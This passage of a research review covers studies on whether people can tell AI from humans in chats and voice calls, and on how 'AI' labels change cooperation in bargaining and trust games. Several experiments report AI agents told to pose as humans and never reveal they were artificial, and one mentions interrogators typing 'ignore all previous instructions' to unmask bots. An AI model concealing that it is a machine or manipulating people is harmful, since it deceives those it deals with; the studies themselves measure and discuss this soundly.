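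Jones and Bergen ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026; early results released in 2025). Conversations lasted up to five minutes. Some AI systems got a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others got a "persona" prompt, which also told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

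| AI system | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Guessing would put every figure at 50%, so interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human much more often than chance. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators comparing each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave. Even ELIZA benefited from this when one interrogator took it for a human and wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

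The 15-minute test addressed the objection that five minutes is too short. Its 205 new participants exchanged nearly three times as many messages but still could not reliably pick out the human.

The persona prompt made a large difference. Without it, interrogators correctly identified the human in nearly two thirds of games against GPT-4.5 and Llama. People are therefore more likely to recognise a bot that nobody has tried hard to disguise, but a fraudster can disguise one with a paragraph of instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones said that prompting the models to pass is "relatively easy".

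Most interrogators made small talk, and in 19% of games they asked directly whether their partner was human. The most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few people did this, and they may have been better judges to begin with. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the models' training data is full of people describing such things. Interrogators did well when they picked a partner as the human because that partner didn't know something any AI should know.

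### Teammates whom nobody had reason to suspect

Most people who meet an undisclosed AI have had no warning. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 786 participants in 471 groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to rank items for winter survival, discuss a moral dilemma about a self-driving car, or invent a film plot.

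The agents had ordinary names such as Kevin and were instructed to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never reveal that they were artificial. Some were supportive and others argued with their teammates. Participants were told only that they would be working with other participants. After the chat, they labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure", which produced 1,572 judgements.

| The teammate was | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure | Total |
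|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

Participants mistook an AI teammate for a human 52% of the time and were unsure another 16%, which is good support for Marchegiani's premise. They also mistook 28% of their human teammates for machines.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well they did, because more of the teammates were human. Leaving out the "not sure" answers, 54% of their judgements were right, but answering "human" every time would have been right 56% of the time.

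Signal detection theory avoids this problem by separating the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one answer. It uses two rates. The hit rate is how often people call an AI an AI, here 217 out of 685, or 0.317. The false-alarm rate is how often they call a human an AI, here 245 out of 887, or 0.276. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

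The z-score converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% has a z-score of 0, and 84% has a z-score of about 1. For these participants,

d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) = −0.476 − (−0.595) ≈ 0.12

A d′ of 0 means a judge does no better than chance. A judge with no bias towards either answer would be right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1, and about 52% of the time with a d′ of 0.12. A judge who becomes more suspicious of everyone identifies more machines correctly but also mistakes more humans for machines, and d′ stays the same. Yan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.007 to 0.257, which includes 0, so the result is compatible with guessing. Leaving out the "not sure" answers also gives a d′ of about 0.12.

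Participants who scored higher on AI literacy were not reliably better at spotting the agents. This is weak evidence, because each person judged only two teammates, too few to measure individual ability well. But Jones and Bergen also found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently improved accuracy.

### Why software noticed what people missed

The chats contained plenty of evidence about which participants were human and which were AI. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on features of the messages, such as vocabulary, tone and timing, and tested it on groups it had not seen. In groups of two humans and one AI, it identified the AI 95% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Removing the timing information made little difference.

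The AI agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than humans did. When participants called a teammate an AI, they tended instead to mention speed, repetition or the sense that the teammate was following a script, and these signs did not reliably show who was human.

Participants misinterpreted some cues. They were more likely to suspect that teammates who replied quickly were machines, but across all the groups the agents replied more slowly than the humans. The researchers had programmed each agent to check the chat about every 25 seconds and post only half the time. Participants also took a chatty style as a sign of a human, although the agents' messages were rated chattier than the humans', probably because the agents had been instructed to write that way. The belief that machines are fast and stiff was once accurate, but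 it can mislead people when a machine is designed to behave differently.

The comparison favoured the software because it had learned from chats labelled with the right answers, while the participants had no practice or feedback and were busy with a task. The participants may also have noticed more than their answers suggest, since they rated AI teammates slightly lower than human ones for humanness (5.10 against 5.40 out of 7) and for trust (5.22 against 5.47). The agents' manner made a bigger difference to trust, with supportive agents scoring 5.57 and argumentative ones 4.87.

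People also miss evidence when they are looking for it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people pairs of written answers about short stories, one by a human and one by an AI, and asked them to pick out either the human's answer or the AI's. People did better than chance in every version, but much less well against the newer model:

| | d′ when picking the AI | d′ when picking the human | Accuracy of a simple statistical model |
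|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 93% |

The text contained only slightly less information than before, so most of the decline came from people failing to use it. GPT-4's answers had been longer than the humans', a difference that was easy to spot. With GPT-5, the best clues were punctuation and typing errors, and people gave them too little weight. Frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not the human ones. Choosing between two answers is usually easier than judging one partner alone, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the 0.12 from the group chats.

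*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could do the detecting for people, by giving automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right in 89%, and the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, in 78%. The persona prompt fooled Claude much as it fooled people, cutting its accuracy from 96% to 59%. GPTZero did well against personas but was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, whose crude replies Claude recognised every time. A detector that works very well on the systems it was built for can therefore do poorly on a different kind of machine.

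### Synthetic voices

People are somewhat better at detecting artificial voices, depending on what they hear. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put average accuracy on fake audio at 62%, but warns that this figure rests on only eight estimates.

Short recordings of cloned voices are the hardest fakes to detect. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played listeners single sentences read by humans and by AI. Listeners could often recognise generic AI voices (d′ of 1.30), but they could barely distinguish clones of real people from human speakers (d′ of 0.10). The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which may have taken away useful clues.

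Adding hesitations to speech doesn't necessarily help listeners tell humans from machines. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the same "uh"s and "um"s into scam-call scripts for human and AI speakers. Their 22 listeners treated pauses and filler words as signs of a human and were right only 37.5% of the time. The study used two human speakers and two AI voices, so the low score may reflect those particular voices more than voices in general, but it shows how the "um"s that Google gave Duplex could lead a listener to think it was human.

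Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared them with results from a similar game in 2021. Accuracy on fake voices hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

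Signal detection analysis suggests that listeners became more suspicious and that the fakes became harder to tell from real speech. The published figures give a d′, a measure of how well listeners told the two apart, of about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more of the fakes, about 80%, but they caught 71%. The real recordings also differed between the two games, which could account for some of the change.

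A voice that sounds human in one sentence can still be recognized as a machine in conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine AI systems that listen and reply in speech, then asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real humans in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' rates were this low even though the researchers had removed some clues by evening out the pauses and discarding conversations in which a system said what it was.

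The systems followed the conversation well, but they spoke with a flat rhythm and misplaced stress, used formal wording, and agreed and gave thanks too often. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least, so experience may help more with voices than with text. These judgements date from September 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may do better. The listeners also heard recordings of under a minute and, unlike someone on a live call, could not ask questions.

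### Warnings and false alarms

All these listeners knew that some of the voices might be artificial. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, also tested people who didn't. They played one group pairs of clips and asked only whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes for 83% of the pairs made up of a real voice and its clone, but for only 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices. A second group, who knew that some voices were AI, identified 61% of the clones. The two groups answered different questions, so comparing these figures doesn't show the effect of a warning. The first group's task is closer to what a parent does when a caller who sounds like their child asks for help.

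It is unclear whether a warning improves detection. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study in which knowing they might encounter fakes affected how well people recognised them. But Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, varied the instructions they gave to 47 listeners and found no overall effect. Their listeners spotted fully synthetic speech less often than chance, yet rated its quality differently from that of real speech. Similarly, Yan's participants gave AI teammates slightly lower ratings without identifying them as AI.

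Even Yan's participants got a kind of warning, because the question "human or AI?" raises the possibility of an AI, and nobody asks it at the end of an ordinary chat. The share of people who would have become suspicious without the question is unknown, but it was probably lower than the 32% of AI teammates that participants identified when asked. People could once rely on context, since anyone who opened a chatbot's website knew they would be talking to a chatbot. Gausen and colleagues point out that companies now also use AI on phone lines and in messaging services, where people may expect a human.

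Encouraging everyone to be suspicious would lead them to accuse some honest humans of being machines. Suppose someone chats with 1,000 partners, 50 of which are AI. At the rates Yan found, that person would correctly accuse 16 machines and wrongly accuse 262 humans. Software as accurate as Müller and Choong's voice detector, which was right 94.5% of the time, would catch 47 of the machines but still flag 52 humans. A machine's truthful statement that it is AI would not put any humans under suspicion.

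### Short chats and long relationships

The text experiments involved strangers and lasted from a few minutes to 15 minutes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) distinguishes passing as an invented character from passing as a particular person. A bot that can play a convincing student for five minutes has not shown that it could replace someone's sister, who shares years of memories with them and whom they may expect to see in person.

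Over several months, someone might catch an artificial partner contradicting itself or notice that it always finds a reason not to meet, but they might also grow fond of it and stop looking for such signs. Tripling the length of the Turing test did not help interrogators, and Hager and colleagues found no simple link between the length of a conversation and how easily judges could classify it, but neither result is much evidence about friendships. An experiment on romance scams ran for a week, which is closer to how such frauds work. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, with practice and feedback for the judges, to find out whether anyone can learn to identify machines reliably.

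## How a partner labelled as AI is treated in cooperation games

Since people often cannot tell whether a partner is human, researchers can give the same partner either label and measure the label's effect. Most of these experiments use games, and they usually find a machine penalty, meaning that people cooperate less with a partner labelled as a machine. The penalty is large in some games and too small to detect in others, and in one experiment people came to prefer the labelled bots.

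### The same bot under two labels

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Talal Rahwan's team, which told prisoner's dilemma players, truthfully or falsely, whether their partner was human. The 698 participants, from the United States and Canada, each played at least 50 rounds with one partner (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, 2019).

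The bot ran on S++, an algorithm that can learn to play effectively within a few rounds. It rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection. Participants cooperated 46% of the time with the bot and 41% of the time with humans, averaged over the "bot" and "human" labels. Cooperation with the bot was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers revealed what it was.

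The article plots the four combinations over the 50 rounds but doesn't give their averages. The table below roughly estimates them from the article's other figures, assuming that the "bot" label lowered the average by ten points whether it was true or false.

| The partner really was | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| A human | about 46% | about 36% |
| A bot | about 51% | about 41% |

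A bot that passed as human got the most cooperation, but an openly labelled bot got less than an openly labelled human, so disclosure more than erased the bot's advantage. Disclosure probably reduced participants' earnings too, because those who cooperated more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.58 in games against bots.

Experience did not reduce the bias. In the first round, the difference between the labels was too small to distinguish from chance. It became clear in the second and third rounds, regardless of what the partner had done before, and lasted through all 50. Cooperation with the labelled bot eventually matched cooperation between labelled humans, but only because cooperation between humans had declined.

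The result is weaker evidence of lasting prejudice than it seems, because the bot adapted to how people treated it. Its algorithm, S++, has a target payoff that starts at the reward for mutual cooperation and falls when the partner defects. As the target falls, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot. A participant who was wary at the start could therefore end up with a less cooperative partner, and would have had less reason to change their mind. A bot that played the same way whatever its label would have better tested whether experience removes the bias.

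As a possible remedy, Ishowo-Oloko's team told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people do better when they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

If disclosure reduces cooperation this much, people might prefer machines that hide what they are. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to such a policy in advance. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, but note that the screen makes hiring fairer as well as better, while hiding a bot's identity may disrespect the person being deceived.

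### ChatGPT as a stand-in

Many AI agents act for a person who gains or loses from the result. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, an experiment with 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played games and 647 tried to identify the AI's decisions. In each game, ChatGPT could decide in place of one of the two players, who still received the payoff. In the groups where ChatGPT's use was disclosed, the other player made two choices, one to apply if a human was deciding and one if ChatGPT was.

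| Decision | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a partner who had trusted them (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Offered to the partner in an ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

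The penalty appeared in all five games, but its meaning differed between them. In the stag hunt, both players got 8 if both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator got only 5, so someone who was sure their partner would cooperate earned most by cooperating too. Doubt about what ChatGPT would do can therefore explain why people cooperated less with it in this game, but greed cannot.

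Kindness mattered even less in the coordination game, where both players chose one of five planets and earned more if they chose the same one. People were less likely to pick the most popular planet when ChatGPT was making the other choice, presumably because its choice was harder to guess. Part of the machine penalty is therefore uncertainty about how a machine will behave.

Some of this caution was justified. The version of ChatGPT used, from January 2023, rarely picked the popular planet and often returned little in the trust game. But it always cooperated in the stag hunt, so participants were wrong to doubt it there. They got no feedback between games, so they could not have learned any of this during the experiment. Participants who had used ChatGPT before penalised it about as much as those who had not.

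In other groups, players could hand a decision to ChatGPT without the partner finding out. The partners expected this to happen often, yet in every game they treated the unknown player like a human. Dvorak's team combined all the decisions into an index of how much they contributed to the players' payoffs. The index was 0.69 for decisions towards humans, 0.65 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards unknown players.

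The format may have exaggerated the difference in how participants treated humans and ChatGPT. Participants who chose for both partners side by side may have felt they were supposed to treat them differently, while those with an unknown partner made only one choice.

Players handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when they could do so secretly and 38% when they had to do so openly. The difference is small, but it fits with people expecting worse treatment if they were open about using an AI. Both rates may overstate how much people wanted ChatGPT's judgement, because handing over a decision also saved them from writing a justification.

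Dvorak and colleagues let some players answer seven questions about their personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, so that ChatGPT could make decisions more like theirs. Other players treated ChatGPT no better as a result. But using ChatGPT still raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because it cooperated reliably. Other players' worse treatment of ChatGPT reduced this gain but did not eliminate it.

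### Humans labelled as AI

People who treat a real AI worse than a human may be reacting to how it plays. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ruled this out by having humans play every part. Their 2,234 participants in the United States bargained in groups of three. Some appeared to the other two as "AI" and others as "Human", and nobody knew their own label.

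In each round, the group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could close a deal by agreeing on a division for ten seconds. The third player could join them or be left with nothing. A point was worth £0.255 at the start and steadily lost value, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each player received a bonus from one round picked at random.

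In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled Human. The players labelled AI were ordinary participants whom the researchers had assigned to their positions at random. They had the same instructions and incentives as everyone else, and they did not know about their label, so they could not adapt their behaviour to it. The gap must therefore come from how others responded to the label and from the effects of that response, such as a player reacting badly to a low offer. At the end, 9% of participants said they had doubted that the AI players were really AI, so the gap might have been slightly larger if everyone had believed it.

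Players labelled AI lost money in two ways. They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled Human. When they were part of it, they received £0.873 on average, compared with £0.996. The contribution of each can be worked out roughly as follows:

- **Worse terms:** the difference of £0.123 per deal, multiplied by the average rate of inclusion (85.9%), comes to about £0.106 a round.
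- **Exclusion:** the difference of 4.7 percentage points, multiplied by the average payoff from a deal (£0.935), comes to about £0.044 a round.

Worse terms account for 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%. By contrast, women in an earlier experiment with the same kind of bargaining earned less than men mostly because other players left them out of deals.

Players labelled AI already got worse terms in the opening offers. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each label offered the Human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4. The gap remained, at about £0.117 a round, when all three players joined the deal, so a rule that only guaranteed AI agents a place in negotiations would leave most of the problem unsolved. In deals between two players, though, people kept only about 0.1 points more with an AI partner than with a Human one, which could be chance. People may have given AI players less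 mainly when they did not need their agreement, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

Players earned £0.805 a round in groups where all three were labelled Human and £0.768 where all three were labelled AI. The label apparently reduced total earnings only a little, and mostly shifted money from players labelled AI to those labelled Human. The gap between these players' earnings did not noticeably shrink over the ten rounds.

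Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether people would be kinder to an AI that represented someone. They told half of the groups that some players might be AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The second description implies that a low offer takes money from a person. The gap was £0.160 with the first description and £0.148 with the second.

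Describing the AI as a delegate may still make a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from a reduction of £0.084 to an increase of £0.069, so the description could have halved the gap or widened it by more than 40%. A test also fell just short of showing that the effect was negligible. Until there is better evidence, it is reasonable to expect that an openly labelled AI sent to bargain for someone may get a worse deal than that person would have, unless it bargains better.

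### Choosing between a human and a bot

In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied how people choose whom to deal with, using a version of the trust game with 675 participants. A selector started each round with 10 points and could keep them or give them all to one of two candidates. The researchers tripled any points given, and the chosen candidate returned a share of them. Both candidates had decided in advance what share they would return. Before choosing, the selector could ask the candidates a question and read their replies. The selector then learned what both candidates had decided, and met a different pair in the next round.

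The bots ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers gave each bot a personality and the rules of the game, but no strategy and no memory of earlier rounds. In the first study, participants did not know that any bots were playing. The bots returned an average of 19.10 points, compared with 11.38 for the humans in the same groups, and wrote messages more than twice as long. Selectors chose humans 53% of the time, which was not statistically different from chance, although an attentive selector might have learned to recognise the bots from these differences.

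#### What a blind choice costs

Suppose a selector always faces one bot and one human and cannot tell which is which. Choosing at random returns 15.24 points on average, the mean of the bot's 19.10 and the human's 11.38. The selector therefore loses 3.86 points a round compared with always choosing the bot, about a fifth of the bot's return. The loss is easy to miss because choosing at random still earns 5.24 points more than keeping the original 10, and the selector has no obvious reason to think the profit could have been 9.10.

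Selectors also credited humans with some of the bots' generosity, because they could not tell where the generous returns came from. In the first round, they expected about 11.8 points from human candidates, who returned 12.9. By the last round, they expected 13.7 from humans, who returned only 9.7, less than the 10 points invested. Over the whole game, they expected 13.7 from the bots, which returned 19.1.

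In groups without bots, selectors' expectations were close to what candidates returned. The hidden bots therefore led selectors to trust humans too much, the opposite of what Dennett feared. Selectors who kept losing money to humans might eventually become suspicious, though.

#### What labels changed

In the second study, Jiang's team told all participants that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups also labelled each candidate. Selectors without labels still chose humans half the time, despite the warning. Selectors with labels chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but 42% in the last five.

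The early preference for humans lowered selectors' returns. In the labelled groups, bots returned 19.18 points on average and humans 12.22. If every pair had contained one of each, choosing the human 59% of the time would have returned 15.07 points, compared with 15.70 for choosing at random and 16.26 for choosing the human 42% of the time. Over the whole game, selectors with labels earned 2.68 points a round less than the best available choice would have returned, and those without labels earned 3.89 less.

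By the final round, selectors with labels expected 18.2 points from bots, still slightly too few, and the labels had not reliably reduced how much they overestimated humans. But they now knew that the bots were more generous. This result is better evidence for disclosure than the prisoner's dilemma experiment is against it, at least where people deal with many partners and see the results. Someone who meets an AI only once would have the initial bias and no chance to correct it.

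The benefit of labels also depends on how the bots behave. These bots were unusually generous, so the labels helped selectors find them. If the bots had returned less than humans, labels would still have been useful to selectors, but they would have permanently steered selectors away from the bots.

### Mistrust or indifference

The machine penalty could reflect mistrust of the machine or indifference to its payoff. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found strong evidence for indifference. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*, the researchers ran nine experiments using four well-known social dilemmas and a new game called Reciprocity. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but were less willing to cooperate in return, though only when they stood to gain from it. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

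In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, even if they expect their partner to cooperate. Concern for the partner may be all that stops them, and people seem to feel less concern for a machine. Making the machine cooperate more reliably makes it safer to exploit without giving people more reason to cooperate.

In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, senior author and philosopher Ophelia Deroy applies this to traffic. If drivers know that an autonomous car will always give way, they may never let one in, and the waiting cars would cause jams for everybody. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe the general pattern as a relationship with unequal obligations, in which people may count on a machine's cooperation without feeling obliged to cooperate in return. But *Human cooperation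 with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that people exploit cooperative AI more in some countries than in others.

A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, collected 162 studies that compared how people treat a human partner and an artificial partner that perform equally well, and could combine the results of 146 of them. The table gives their estimates as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means that people showed less of the response towards the machine.

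| Response | Studies | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping or sharing | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust reported in questionnaires | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |

People were clearly less generous to machines than to other people, but relied on them about as much. The studies of helping and sharing included dictator games, in which one player decides how much money to give and the other has no say. The giver gains nothing by being generous, so these games measure concern for the partner separately from expectations about what the partner will do.

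Zhou's team searched for studies in February 2024, so most of the evidence predates the AI agents that people now talk with. The trust results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. An average near zero could therefore combine cases where people trusted machines less with cases where people trusted them more.

This helps to reconcile the review with Dvorak's experiment. Dvorak's participants trusted ChatGPT 12 percentage points less often than they trusted humans, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is larger than the review's average for trust, but individual studies can differ from the average by that much. The seven-point fall in the prisoner's dilemma is about 0.14 standard deviations, within the review's range for strategic choices. The review found no significant difference in economic games, but people may still trust or cooperate with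 AI less, by enough to matter to a company whose agents make thousands of deals.

### A group game without a detectable penalty

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) expected groups to cooperate less when one member was labelled as AI, but they did not find this. The 236 participants played in groups of three humans and one simple computer program, which the researchers labelled as human in some groups and as AI in others. In each of ten rounds, each player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among all four.

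Each token contributed to the pot returned 0.375 to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.625 but the group gained overall. Average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a statistical test indicated that the true difference was less than 5 tokens in either direction. The label also made no clear difference to whether participants cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

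The researchers call this "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that under the conditions of the game, people followed the same norms of cooperation with or without an AI in the group. One condition was that players saw only the group's total contribution, not each member's. Depending on the group, the program playing as the fourth member gave all its tokens every round, gave none, or matched the average. Its strategy made little difference to what people contributed, so it is not surprising that they did not react to its label.

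Human partners also received most of the benefit. Of the 1.125 tokens that each contribution gave to others, 0.75 went to the two humans and 0.375 to the program. A participant who held back because they didn't care about the program would have hurt the humans twice as much as the program. Mutzner's team contrasts this with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, which did find less cooperation in groups where participants believed that all their partners were machines. In that experiment, rewards and punishments from other players together closed the gap, but punishment alone did not.

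The experiment rules out a large penalty in this game but not a small one. Five tokens is about 0.24 standard deviations, so the test could have missed an effect as small as the one in Dvorak's prisoner's dilemma. The test also treated participants as independent, although they were reacting to the contributions of others in their group, so the result is probably less precise than it looks. In the bargaining experiment, which shares two authors with this one, the gap between the labels was 0.44 standard deviations, and this experiment would very likely have detected a penalty that large.

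### Why the penalty varies

The most important difference between these games is whether people gain by treating a machine badly. A bargainer who offers the AI player one point less can keep that point or use it to win over the other player, whereas someone who rejects a generous bot as a partner loses money. This could explain why ten rounds were enough to overcome the bias against AI in Jiang's partner-choice experiment but not in Godazgar's bargaining experiment.

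People also need the right kind of feedback to learn from repeated rounds. The participants in the 2019 prisoner's dilemma played 50 rounds with a single partner, so they never saw how a partner of the other kind would have treated them. Jiang's selectors saw what both candidates would return in every round, but this helped them learn about bots only when they knew which candidates were bots. In the group game, participants saw only the total, so they could not judge any individual and had no particular reason to single out the AI.

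The remaining factor is who receives the money. People give much less to a machine when only the machine benefits, and Godazgar and colleagues cite experiments in which people bargained more favourably with an AI once they understood that a human would receive its earnings. Dvorak's participants knew that a human would receive the AI's earnings, and their ultimatum offers to ChatGPT were only 6% lower than their offers to humans. However, calling the AI a delegate made no clear difference in the bargaining game. A human beneficiary probably reduces the penalty without removing it, but measuring the reduction would require an experiment that varied only the beneficiary.

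A disclosure rule would therefore affect some honest AI agents more than others. An agent that offers a service people can try, compare and use again has a good chance of overcoming the initial bias. This is much harder for an agent that phones a stranger once to ask for a refund or negotiate a price, because the stranger has no record to judge it by and may gain from giving it less. The agent would have to reduce the bias during that one call, perhaps through fair behaviour or the conversation itself.

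## Social intelligence as a means of cooperation and of manipulation

To overcome a stranger's bias within one call, an agent has to work out what the stranger wants and respond to it. This takes social intelligence, the ability to understand others' beliefs, aims and feelings and act on that understanding. An agent could use the same ability to find a deal that suits both sides, or to find out which worry will make the stranger give in.

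### Four capabilities for cooperation

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research programme on machines that help people and other machines improve their joint welfare. Most AI researchers had tried to make individual systems more intelligent. Dafoe and colleagues wanted the field to improve "social intelligence" too, by which they meant a group's ability to cooperate effectively on the problems it faces. Groups cooperate better when their members understand each other, but a member who understands the others very well can also use that understanding against them.

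In a 2021 Nature commentary, *Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues complained that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms influenced billions of people while understanding little about them. They urged scientists to reconceive AI as "deeply social". According to the University of Waterloo's summary, they also wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists, among others.

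Dafoe, Hughes and their colleagues list four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. An AI agent might need these when it phones a garage to arrange a repair for its client.

Understanding means considering what others will do and the beliefs and preferences behind it. For example, the mechanic says that Friday is difficult. If the agent realises that she doesn't want to order an expensive part for a customer who may never turn up, it can address that worry instead of arguing about Friday.

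Communication requires common ground, the background knowledge that both sides share. Without it, "by the end of the day" may mean five o'clock to the mechanic and midnight to the agent. Each side also needs a reason to believe the other. Players in a stag hunt have one, because a player whose promise to cooperate is believed earns most by keeping it. Trust is harder to establish when interests conflict. The mechanic and the client both want the car repaired, but either could gain by lying about what price they would accept.

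Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others can believe. The agent might say, "If you order the part today, my client will pay a £60 deposit now." The mechanic can believe this because the client would lose the deposit by not turning up. Commitment can make cooperation the better choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. With the payoffs given earlier, the other player must choose between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so even a selfish player cooperates.

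Institutions are the norms, rules and organisations that support the other three. The mechanic takes the deposit by card because the bank has a procedure for disputes, and the client chose the garage because of its reviews. Dafoe and colleagues think society will have to decide which norms of communication machines should follow, such as declaring that they are machines and committing to avoid deception. An agent could follow either of these norms while breaking the other.

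### Adding messages to a game-playing algorithm

Simple messages can greatly increase cooperation, even when the machine sending them has no detailed picture of its partner's mind. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, compared 25 algorithms in simulated two-player games. The best all-rounder was S++, the algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko's team later used in their experiment on disclosure. S++ did well with other algorithms, but with people it cooperated only about as often as people cooperated with each other, which was not very often. Crandall's team suspected that it needed to talk, so they built a version called S# (pronounced "S sharp") that could. It works roughly like this:

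1. S# uses the rules of the game to compute a set of "experts", each of which is a strategy or a simple way of learning one.
2. It estimates how much each expert could earn and keeps those that could reach its target, the average payoff per round that it considers achievable.
3. Among these, it looks for experts whose plans fit what its partner last proposed. If there are none, it goes back to the full list from step 2.
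4. It picks an expert, follows it for several rounds and sends messages about what that expert is doing.
5. It adjusts the target according to what it earned and returns to step 2.

S++ lacks the third step and the messages. Most learning algorithms would be hard to extend with such messages because their inner workings do not correspond to anything a person would say. Each of S#'s experts follows a recognisable plan, so the researchers could write messages that match it.

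In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played repeated games with each other and with S#. At the start of each round, players in some groups could choose from 19 ready-made messages to send. These messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the partner was a human or S#. S# sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise, so its success did not come from being nicer.

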